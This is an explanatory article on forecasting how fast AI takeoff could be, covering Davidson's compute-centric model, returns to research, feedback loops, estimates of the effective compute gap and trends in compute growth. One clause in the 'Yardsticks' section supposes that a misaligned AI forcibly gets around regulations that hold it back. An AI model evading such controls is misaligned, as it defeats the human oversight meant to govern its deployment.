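# Open questions in forecasting AI takeoff speed, and the uncertain parameters behind them

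## What takeoff speed means and how it is modelled

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a substantial part of cognitive work to automating all of it and exceeding human ability. Takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. Forecasts range from a few months to several decades, mostly because they depend on a handful of quantities that nobody has measured well.

Takeoff speed is a different question from timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. That level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do virtually every cognitive task a human can. Someone can expect AGI within five years and still expect a slow takeoff. Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she suspects many people who worry little about AI risk expect AGI soon, followed by a long wait before it transforms the physical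 world.

The arrival date of AGI and the speed of takeoff affect each other, as Tom Davidson explains in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If AGI is easy to train, the gap between today's systems and AGI is small, so takeoff has to be short. But for a given difficulty of training AGI, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because the systems that precede it do less to speed up research. Davidson cares about takeoff speed mainly because it affects risk. A fast takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and it raises the chance that one actor gets far ahead of everybody else.

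### Yardsticks

Any measure of takeoff needs a start and an end, and writers choose different ones. Davidson separates capabilities takeoff, which is how fast AI systems improve around human level, from impact takeoff, which is how fast their effect on the world grows. Impact takeoff can be slow despite a fast capabilities takeoff if regulation and caution keep capable AI out of the economy for decades. It can also be faster than capabilities takeoff if rules hold AI back until a misaligned system forcibly gets around them.

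Davidson's main measure of takeoff speed is the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so "20% of tasks" means tasks that accounted for 20% of the pay. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably put AI to the task within a year of making it a priority. "Automate" requires enough chips to replace everyone who does the work. The measure therefore describes what AI could do, and actual adoption may lag well behind. Davidson concedes that nobody can currently measure these percentages in a straightforward way, and the figures come from a growth model.

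Other forecasters measure the time between named milestones. The classic interval runs from AGI to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses finer research milestones, including the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI that can take over all of AI research. Milestones are easier to picture than percentages, but people define them differently. Cotra points out that people with the very shortest timelines tend to mean a weaker form of AGI, which lengthens the takeoff they expect after it.

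She prefers to count how many years of ordinary progress fit into one calendar year. Her baseline is the average pace of the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She supposes that AI automates all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace each later year contains. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or only to keep up its old pace.

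William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the same kind of unit in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where they argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, by their count, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Other estimates in this unit cover a narrower kind of progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that three years of progress in AI itself would most likely fit into one year, and possibly ten. Other technologies, such as batteries, might hardly change in that year.

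Economic growth is the measure of takeoff speed with the longest historical record. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Davidson turns this test into a ratio between successive doubling times, and calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In the historical series he uses, the four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and every doubling since then has had a ratio below 2. He also measures how long annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%, compared with a recent rate of about 3%.

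Output figures have the advantage that statisticians already collect them, but economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist. Output figures can also understate large increases in cognitive labour. In Davidson's growth model, an infinite supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house.

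### The same events, fast and slow

A calculation in a reply to the forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows how far these measures can disagree. It assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. It also assumes that human output stays at 100 while AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
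|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output first doubles within a single year between years 4 and 5. Over the previous four years it rises by 98%, and it would double if human output grew by even 1% a year, so this is effectively a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Yet annual growth climbs from 5% to 20% in about sixteen months, which is fast by ordinary standards. Someone who looked only at the pace of AI progress would see no takeoff, because AI output grows at a constant rate, tripling every year.

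So "fast" and "slow" carry little information until the speaker names a yardstick.

### From Good to the quantitative models

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that people would not need to invent anything else after the first such machine.

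Good's paragraph gives no rate for the intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about that rate in late 2008, in a long series of blog posts later collected in a book. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated the disagreement as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a mind gains when it uses the ability it has to improve itself.

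He illustrated the possible answers with the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, though he said he was not arguing by analogy. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split further atoms. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron brings about, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay; with the same k and no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace therefore depends on both the return per round and how long a round takes, and both factors reappear in the later models.

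For AI, a k below 1 means a fizzle, in which exponentially more computing power yields only linear gains. A k slightly above 1 resembles economic history. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson, who expected AI to join the world economy gradually and reduce the economy's doubling time to between a month and a year. Yudkowsky defended a k far above 1. He argued that evolution produced large gains in hominid ability without exponentially growing effort, and that humans have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, as an AI could.

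Christiano focused on the period before anyone has built AGI. He argued that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would already transform the world. He therefore expected continuous acceleration. He also used the term "slow takeoff" differently from Bostrom. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, while Christiano's allows the world economy to double in four years, compared with about twenty years for the most recent doublings.

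Forecasts became quantitative once they were based on compute (computing power). Cotra's "biological anchors" report used analogies with brains and trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI. Davidson then extended this framework to include weaker AI systems and the help they would give to research.

### Effective compute

Models of this family start from effective compute, which is the physical computation that goes into training an AI, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

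effective compute = software × physical compute

The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's report gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Better algorithms therefore help a developer in the same way as more chips.

Davidson's simplest estimate of takeoff speed divides the increase in effective compute needed to reach AGI, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten), by the rate at which effective compute grows. In his illustration, AGI needs a million times more effective compute than some weaker AI, or six OOMs. Spending on training grows at 30% a year, the computation that a dollar buys at 40%, and software efficiency at 40%. These continuously compounding rates add up to 110%, so effective compute roughly triples every year and takes about 13 years to grow a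 millionfold. Halving the number of OOMs or doubling the growth rate would halve that time.

The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes constant growth rates. An AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work can presumably do some AI research, so the growth rates should rise as AI becomes more capable. Estimating how much they rise requires modelling how research improves software.

### The growth equation

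The usual account comes from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a version that, written as a growth rate, reads:

(dA/dt)/A = A^(−b) R^l

A is software efficiency, and the left-hand side is its proportional growth rate. R is research input, which one can think of as the number of researchers.

The exponents b and l represent two kinds of diminishing returns, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call by their traditional names, "fishing out" and "stepping on toes". Fishing out means that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and b sets how fast this happens. If b = 1 and the team stays the same, the software's growth rate halves when the software becomes twice as good. Stepping on toes means that people who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts or wait for each other,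 and a lower l means more of this waste. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if l = 1 but raises it by only 41% if l = 0.5.

Suppose first that humans do all the research and that their number grows steadily. Adding researchers speeds up progress while harder problems slow it, until the two effects balance and b times the growth rate of A equals l times the growth rate of R. From then on, software grows l/b times as fast as research input. That ratio is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2 and research input grows by 20% a year, software grows by 40% a year, and its growth rate doesn't accelerate as long as research input keeps growing at 20%.

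When AI supplies R, R rises in proportion to A, because on a fixed stock of chips, software that runs twice as efficiently can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(l−b). If l exceeds b, so that r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and each doubling of A takes less time than the last. If r equals 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

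Some invented numbers show how sharp the divide is. Let b be 1 and let the first doubling after full automation take four months. With l at 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and the entire infinite series fits into less than fourteen months. With l at 0.5, each takes 41% longer than the one before, and the fifth doubling alone takes sixteen months. (The comparison with Yudkowsky's reactor is close but inexact. A constant k above 1 gives exponential growth, which r = 1 already provides; r above 1 gives something faster.)

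Progress cannot become infinite in fourteen months. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, that hardware speed is limited, and that r must eventually drop below 1 as software nears physical limits. They also question the step from A to R. The step is reasonable when better software makes AI cheaper to run, because the savings pay for more copies. When better software makes AI smarter instead, the modeller has to decide how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth, and making R proportional to A is an assumption. The equation also leaves out data and the compute that experiments use.

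An r below 1 still allows a burst of fast progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) note in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that automating research speeds up progress at first because R jumps. The value of r determines whether the pace then rises or falls. A large enough jump could produce several years' worth of progress in one year before the pace slowed.

### Three loops

AI can also improve the chips it runs on, so Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and everything else except hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

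The software loop could be the fastest because its rounds are so short. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, and improving a finished model takes much less. A better chip design has to be manufactured before it can be used, and at recent rates of expansion, factories need about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. Building a new factory takes years. Two loops with equal returns per round can therefore run at very different speeds.

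AI will probably take over software research before hardware research. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the training data themselves. Much of the skill in chip design, by contrast, passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and hardware experiments happen in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robots.

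The slower feedback loops make sustained acceleration more likely. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress accelerates after full automation at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. They reason that the last figure is high because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, while doubling the effort put into software research is not guaranteed to double its output.

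The fast and slow views that Cotra describes differ largely over which feedback loops are necessary. If software improvements can drive accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion, and takeoff could last months. If the loop has to include mines and factories, takeoff will last years at least.

### The uncertain parameters

Seven quantities do most of the work in forecasts of takeoff speed.

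- The effective compute gap is the factor by which training an AI that can do all cognitive tasks needs more effective compute than training one that can do 20% of them.
- The growth rate of effective compute, from spending, chips and software together, sets how quickly developers cross that gap.
- The progress speed-up is the rate of AI progress with AI assistance divided by the rate without it, and its present value shows how far the feedback has already begun.
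- Returns to research, r, determine whether fully automated software research speeds up or peters out.
- Experiment compute may be a bottleneck, since a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.
- Some research tasks may resist automation for years, and a few stubborn ones could hold back all the rest.
- Lags in training, testing and adoption separate an AI that could do a task from an AI that does it.

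## The size of the effective compute gap

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, the summary of his report, Davidson (2023) estimates the effective compute gap at about 4 OOMs, which means training AGI would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. He considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. By his rough calculation, people working without AI help would need about eight years to cross a gap of 4 OOMs, but only two or three years to cross 2 OOMs.

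To place AGI on this scale, Davidson has to assume that some amount of compute would have been enough to train it with 2020 algorithms. He supposes that experts in 2020 receive the compute and have two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. His median guess is 10^36 FLOP, about 300 billion times as much as a training run that developers had already completed when he wrote. An AI that can perform 20% of tasks would then need 10^32 FLOP.

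Davidson admits that a start at 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thinks 5% would be too low, because AI might get there through a few isolated successes such as driverless cars. By 50%, AI might already have transformed the world. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if organisations used it wherever it was profitable. (World output is about $100 trillion, roughly half of it goes to workers, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion.)

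The effective compute gap depends on what AI can do, even if only one copy is running. Requiring enough chips to replace all workers usually changes Davidson's results by less than a year, because training an AI takes much more compute than running it. By his best guesses, the world could run about 10 trillion copies of AGI by the time anyone had trained the first one.

### The Full Takeoff Model

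Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates takeoff in short time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts this into the share of tasks that AI can perform. AIs then take over those tasks in research and in the wider economy, and people move to the tasks that remain. The extra research improves software and chips, and the extra output pays for more chips, so the next step starts with a larger training run.

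Automation raises output in two ways. Suppose AI performs half of all tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many workers and output doubles. AIs may also do far more of their own half than people did, which raises output further until the human tasks become the limit. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and, given Davidson's guess about how severely the remaining tasks limit output, by at most 1/(1−x)^3. The multiplier is between 1.25 and 2 when AI performs 20% of tasks, and between 2 and 8 when it performs half. The same multipliers apply to research input. Davidson also assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value when it can perform 6% of tasks, and then spend much more on it.

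Davidson's model uses the gap to set the curve that relates effective compute to the share of tasks AI can automate. The forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that he estimates only the 20% and 100% points and interpolates between them. With a gap of 4 OOMs, the model's code puts the 50% point at about 10^33.7 FLOP, so AI needs 1.7 OOMs to go from 20% to 50% and another 2.3 to reach 100%. The curve extends down to 10^30 FLOP, where automation begins. On the same curve, the gap would be 5.4 OOMs if it were measured from 5% and 2.3 if it were measured from 50%. Starting at 20% is therefore fine as long as gaps are compared only with others that start at the same percentage.

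### Evidence from brains

Nobody has measured the gap directly, so Davidson looks for places where ability varies with something like compute. Among people, a brain that is 10% bigger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. It takes about 24 successive increases of 10% to make a brain ten times bigger, so extending the trend gives some 120 extra points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. (He calls the extrapolation heroic, and it is: healthy adult brains differ by nothing like a factor of ten.)

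The gap in training compute depends on how much a bigger brain has to learn. A tenfold larger AI model may also need ten times as much training data, and therefore 100 times the training compute, which suggests a gap of 2 OOMs. If a bigger brain learns from the same amount of experience, the gap is only 1 OOM.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an external reviewer says they know of no evidence that people with bigger brains learn from more data, and would halve the 2 OOMs. Comparisons between species give better evidence. Cats have about 250 million cortical neurons and take two weeks from birth to reach a certain stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist. Humans have 16.3 billion and take eight months. But by the reviewer's figures, development takes eight weeks per billion neurons in cats and only two in humans, so learning time seems to grow more slowly than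 the number of neurons.

Comparisons between chimpanzees and humans also suggest a small gap. Some people go further and argue that a modest change in the primate brain suddenly made science and technology possible, so AI may make a similar leap. The usual objection is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for engineering ability, so they may be bad at it for reasons that have little to do with brain size. Davidson tries to answer this objection by imagining a history in which evolution selects for speed and produces cheetahs and falcons, then humans, who run slowly but build rockets. He thinks such a history would be two or three times as likely if a new technique could suddenly improve AI by several orders of magnitude. He changes his estimate only a little, because the history is hypothetical and would be a single case.

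A more serious weakness of all the brain comparisons is that AI has a different design from primate brains and very uneven strengths. Primate brains have similar designs, so a scaled-up chimpanzee might overtake people at most tasks at about the same time. AI can be good enough to automate many tasks while still being very bad at others, which makes the gap wider than the brain comparisons suggest. Davidson acknowledges this, and the reviewer concludes that the brain evidence gives only a lower limit for the gap, possibly a very loose one.

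### Evidence from AI systems

OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as to train GPT-2. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If each took 300 times as much compute, the two together would take 90,000 times as much, or about 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The weak point in this estimate is his impression of how much better GPT-3 was. Someone who thought one such improvement would be enough could get 2.5 OOMs from the same two models.

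We learn more by comparing tasks than by comparing models, and an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec helps show why. He pictured AI's abilities as a tide rising over a landscape, with arithmetic and chess on low ground and science and art in the mountains. Davidson uses this image to illustrate the gap, and the reviewer makes it more precise. In the reviewer's version, a region's area represents the market value of a kind of work, and its height represents how hard that work is for AI compared with people, measured in OOMs of training compute. The gap then depends on how much the height varies between regions.

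Davidson projects that successive GPT models will solve some language benchmarks about 4 OOMs of compute earlier than others. He expects the gap to be larger for paid work, which is much more varied than language benchmarks. Differences in training could widen it further. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, learned largely by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) and took about 4 OOMs more compute to train than GPT-1, a language model of nearly the same size. The reviewer notes that these differences may add up, so the hardest task learned by trial and error could need over 8 OOMs more compute than the easiest language task, though this matters only if both tasks have economic value.

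Davidson's full report also looks at progress within single fields, such as the climb from beginner to master at Go. According to AI Impacts, AI took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts, which seems to favour a wide gap. The reviewer thinks this evidence addresses the wrong question. It could overstate the gap, because only the very best Go players can make a living from the game, so the range from beginner to master is much wider than the range of skill that anyone pays for. It could also understate the gap, because a single game leaves out the differences between tasks, which could be far larger. Davidson points out that AI crossed the range of professional players much faster than the range that includes amateurs. He adds that investment in those games grew more slowly, and that AI was not speeding up the research.

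The case for a gap above 5 OOMs comes mainly from horizon length. Cotra's biological anchors report uses this term for how long a model has to run on each piece of its training data, which is different from the length of task the finished AI can complete. Training with longer horizons takes more compute, and a month is about 5 OOMs longer than ten seconds. If short-horizon training is enough for 20% of tasks but some of the others need horizons of months, the gap exceeds 5 OOMs. This is far from certain, because an AI trained on short problems might learn to string them together into long projects without long-horizon training.

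Practical obstacles in the workplace lower the estimate of the gap. Davidson cites a 2018 finding by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that most occupations contain some tasks suited to machine learning, but that few are fully automatable and firms usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. An AI that can "readily" perform a task must do so without much of this redesign. It may therefore need to be flexible enough to work around missing information and awkward handovers, which is close to what AGI needs. The more these obstacles matter, the smaller the gap between the 20% and 100% marks. Davidson gives no figure for the effect.

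### How the evidence becomes 4 OOMs

The gap also has an upper limit, because AI that can perform 20% of tasks must need more compute than AI that cannot. Davidson's median requirement for AGI is 10^36 FLOP, and a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP had not produced AI that could perform 20% of tasks. The limit is therefore about 11.5 OOMs, although his summary gives 7.5, apparently by mistake. He judges that even 300 times as much compute, or about 10^27 FLOP, would not have been enough, which lowers the limit to 9 OOMs.

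This limit depends on the estimate of how much compute AGI requires. Davidson also considers more aggressive assumptions, with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP. At that median, the same argument would cap the gap at 4 OOMs, which is his best guess for its actual size.

Davidson settles on 4 OOMs by judgement. He thinks that a gap below 2 OOMs fits badly with how AI improves with scale and with how uneven its abilities are, and that a gap much above 5 fits badly with the evidence from brains. The reviewer objects that this treats lower limits as estimates. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 4, then the gap is at least 4, and it makes no sense to average the two limits to 3. The reviewer would give much more weight to the differences between tasks and suspects that Davidson's figure is too low.

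The objection is right about averaging, but part of the disagreement comes from definitions. The reviewer measures from the easiest valuable task to the hardest, while Davidson starts at 20%. On Davidson's curve, the range from the first automated task to the last is 6 OOMs when the gap is 4, so a spread of 4 OOMs between benchmarks is compatible with a gap of less than 4. Still, paid work surely varies more than language benchmarks do. Within Davidson's framework, the upper half of his range looks better supported than the lower half.

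Davidson's simulations, however, favor a narrower gap. According to the Open Philanthropy summary, he ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameter values, redrawing them whenever they implied that existing AI could automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research. This removed many combinations of a wide gap and a low compute requirement for AGI, because they imply that automation starts at less compute than existing systems use. As a result, the median gap fell from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

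### Whether one scale is enough

All these estimates put AI on a single scale, but AI might improve in ways the scale cannot represent. The reviewer gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to reason in steps before it answers. This changes what an existing model can do, which measures of training efficiency don't capture. The reviewer would not be shocked if a few tricks of this kind took AI the rest of the way within a few years. Davidson gives about a 6% chance of a jump around human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. A new method would not narrow the gap, though, if it arrived before AI reached 20% and reduced the compute needed to learn every task by the same factor.

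Effective compute also assumes that a software improvement multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. The reviewer doubts this and cites Droppo and Elibol (2021), who compared transformers, the design behind modern language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Measured from a common starting point, every tenfold increase in a transformer's compute was worth a fifteenfold increase for an LSTM. If the pattern held from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, someone who measured the advantage at the lower end would underestimate it about 150-fold at the upper end. A gap of 4 OOMs in LSTM compute would be only 3.4 OOMs in transformer compute. Nobody can be confident in a pattern extended over twelve OOMs, but the example shows that the size of the gap may depend on which algorithms define the scale.

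Compute used to run a model also complicates estimates of the gap. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks that letting AI think for longer could shrink the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. The reviewer thinks the case for this trade-off is strong enough that the model should include it by default. The trade-off would narrow the gap only if hard tasks benefited more than easy ones.

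The scale leaves out training data as well. If good data for the hardest tasks is scarce, AI could stall between 20% and 100% even if developers have all the compute they need. Davidson suggests that a more complete framework might define a joint gap in compute and data, which developers could cross with more of either.

### How a wider gap can bring AGI forward

The size of the gap controls Davidson's trade-off between takeoff speed and timelines. If the requirement for AGI stays at 10^36 FLOP and the gap widens to 6 orders of magnitude, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^32. Takeoff then lasts longer but ends earlier.

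Whether to accept the trade-off depends on why one believes in a wide gap. The start of the gap should move down, as it does here, if the easy tasks are easier than expected, but if the hard tasks are harder, the end should move up and AGI needs more compute. Davidson includes this second possibility in his best argument for a slow takeoff, where he suggests using a wide gap to argue for a high AGI requirement instead of using the AGI requirement to limit the gap.

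The model's code mixes the two up by spacing all tasks, including those below 20%, in proportion to the gap. If someone raises the compute requirement for AGI a thousandfold but leaves the 20% mark at 10^32 FLOP, the gap grows from 4 OOMs to 7, and the requirements change as follows.

| Share of tasks AI can perform | FLOP needed, gap of 4 OOMs | FLOP needed, gap of 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
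| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| Start of automation | 10^30 | 10^28.5 |

Although the only changed assumption is that the hardest tasks are harder, AI now reaches 5% of tasks with less than a tenth of the compute previously required. The "wake-up" at 6% comes about two and a half years sooner, and investment rises sooner with it. If the curve below 20% is unchanged, takeoff in this scenario lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6.

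Davidson defends the link because if tasks lie close together above 20%, they probably lie close together below it too. This is a reasonable default. But he also expects the stretch from about 1% to 20% to be at least as long as the stretch from 20% to 100%, whereas in his best-guess curve it is less than half as long.

The rule that a slower takeoff means earlier AGI holds when the gap changes and everything else stays the same, but whatever widens the gap may well affect other parameters. For example, the practical obstacles that keep AI from doing the harder tasks might also make it a poor replacement for human researchers. With a gap of 7 OOMs, weaker substitution between AI and human work, and no option to replace training with thinking time, the model gives a slower takeoff and later AGI, even with the AGI requirement unchanged at 10^36 FLOP.

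### Whether AI has passed the 20% mark

In 2023 Davidson thought that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He reasoned that automating 1% should add about $500 billion a year to world output, while the AI market was valued at only $10 billion to $100 billion. At that rate, automating 20% should add about $10 trillion a year, and AI companies earn far less than that.

Revenue is a poor test of whether AI has passed the 20% mark, however. It can understate what AI is able to do, because the 20% also includes tasks that organisations could readily hand to AI but have not, and because customers keep some of the value that AI creates. Test scores can overstate it, because a model may answer exam questions about a job and still need years of engineering before it can do the work.

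If AI cannot yet perform 20% of tasks, the 20% mark lies above the effective compute of the best current system, which lowers the upper limit on the gap. For example, if AGI needs 10^36 FLOP and a system trained with 10^29 FLOP cannot perform 20% of tasks, the gap is less than 7 OOMs. Each further tenfold increase in effective compute that fails to reach 20% lowers the limit by another OOM. Takeoff would start later than many people expect and then go faster.

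Suppose that AI passed 20% at 10^28 FLOP. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, the gap is 8 OOMs, at the top of Davidson's range, and takeoff could be long. But AGI might need only 10^32 FLOP, in which case the gap is 4 OOMs and takeoff could end soon. So knowing when AI passed 20% isn't enough to determine how long takeoff will last. But if AGI hasn't arrived yet, the gap must be at least as large as the increase in effective compute since that point.

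To estimate the gap better, researchers would have to measure how the share of tasks AI can do grows with effective compute. They could draw a large sample of tasks, weight each by 2020 pay, and test a series of models on it, giving every model the same limited help from engineers. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines the tasks as small enough that AI either can or cannot do each one, and includes the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical repair. Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they used, and researchers would have to agree on how much additional compute would match the gains from newer software.

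The sample and the weights have to stay fixed because tasks lose market value once machines do them cheaply. The reviewer mentions machine translation as a possible example and suggests checking whether Davidson's results change with weights from 2000 or 2010. The reviewer also proposes running the model from 2012 to see how well it predicts the next ten years, but that would be a weaker test because Davidson probably chose some of the parameters to fit those years.

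Measurements on a fixed sample of tasks could distinguish a narrow gap from a wide one long before AGI. On Davidson's curve, going from 10% to 20% of tasks takes AI 0.9 OOMs of effective compute if the gap is 4 OOMs, and 1.7 if it is 8. Going from 20% to 50% takes 1.7 and 3.4 OOMs, respectively. The last few tasks could still need far more compute than the curve implies. The economy will also create new tasks, some of which AI may be unable to do. Davidson counts those tasks in the requirement for AGI, but then the compute needed to reach AGI can change while developers are still working towards it.

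## How fast effective compute grows

The time it takes to cross the gap depends on how fast physical compute and software efficiency grow. Outsiders could track the growth of physical compute fairly well until early 2025. Estimates of software progress vary widely.

### Physical compute

The compute used in the largest training runs for language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. The 90% interval is 4x to 6x. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise 3.5x a year, and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as the year before, which together give compute growth of about 5.2x a year.

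It is hard to tell whether the trend still holds, because developers of closed models have published little about their training runs since early 2025. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the fivefold annual trend has held, the largest run in November 2026 should use more than eight times as much, but no published figure confirms a run of that size. Growth may also have slowed. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho remarks that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

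Developers' total computing capacity is easier to observe. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures to roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip), which is growth of about 4x a year. The same chips also serve customers and run experiments, and Epoch AI reports that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute. The largest run could therefore grow faster than a company's total capacity for a while by taking a bigger share of it.

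The supply of chips grows more slowly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. OpenAI and Anthropic have outpaced the industry by increasing their share of the world's AI compute, which stood at 15–20% at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Their compute could then grow only as fast as the world's.

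To keep up 4x growth after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. In June 2026, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A few more doublings would be possible only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

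Power and construction also limit how fast compute can grow. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but known plans imply slower growth. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be a 2.5-fold increase in about 14 months, compared with a fourfold increase on the earlier trend. Developers could get around single-site limits by spreading a training run over several sites.

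Some of the past growth also came from longer training runs, which cannot keep lengthening for many years. Runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and at that rate would last a full year by around 2029 (90% interval 2026 to 2036). Without this contribution, growth would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. So 5x fits the past well, but 2.5x to 4x a year looks more likely by the end of the decade, unless AI itself speeds up the economy.

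### Estimating software progress

Researchers measure software progress by how much less training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a certain score took 10^24 FLOP last year and takes a third of that now, software has improved threefold. "Software" here includes training data, although most authors call the combination algorithmic progress.

The best-known estimate, about 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a statistical model to 230 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Ho now gives the 95% interval as 1.5x to 64x. The statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in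 either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

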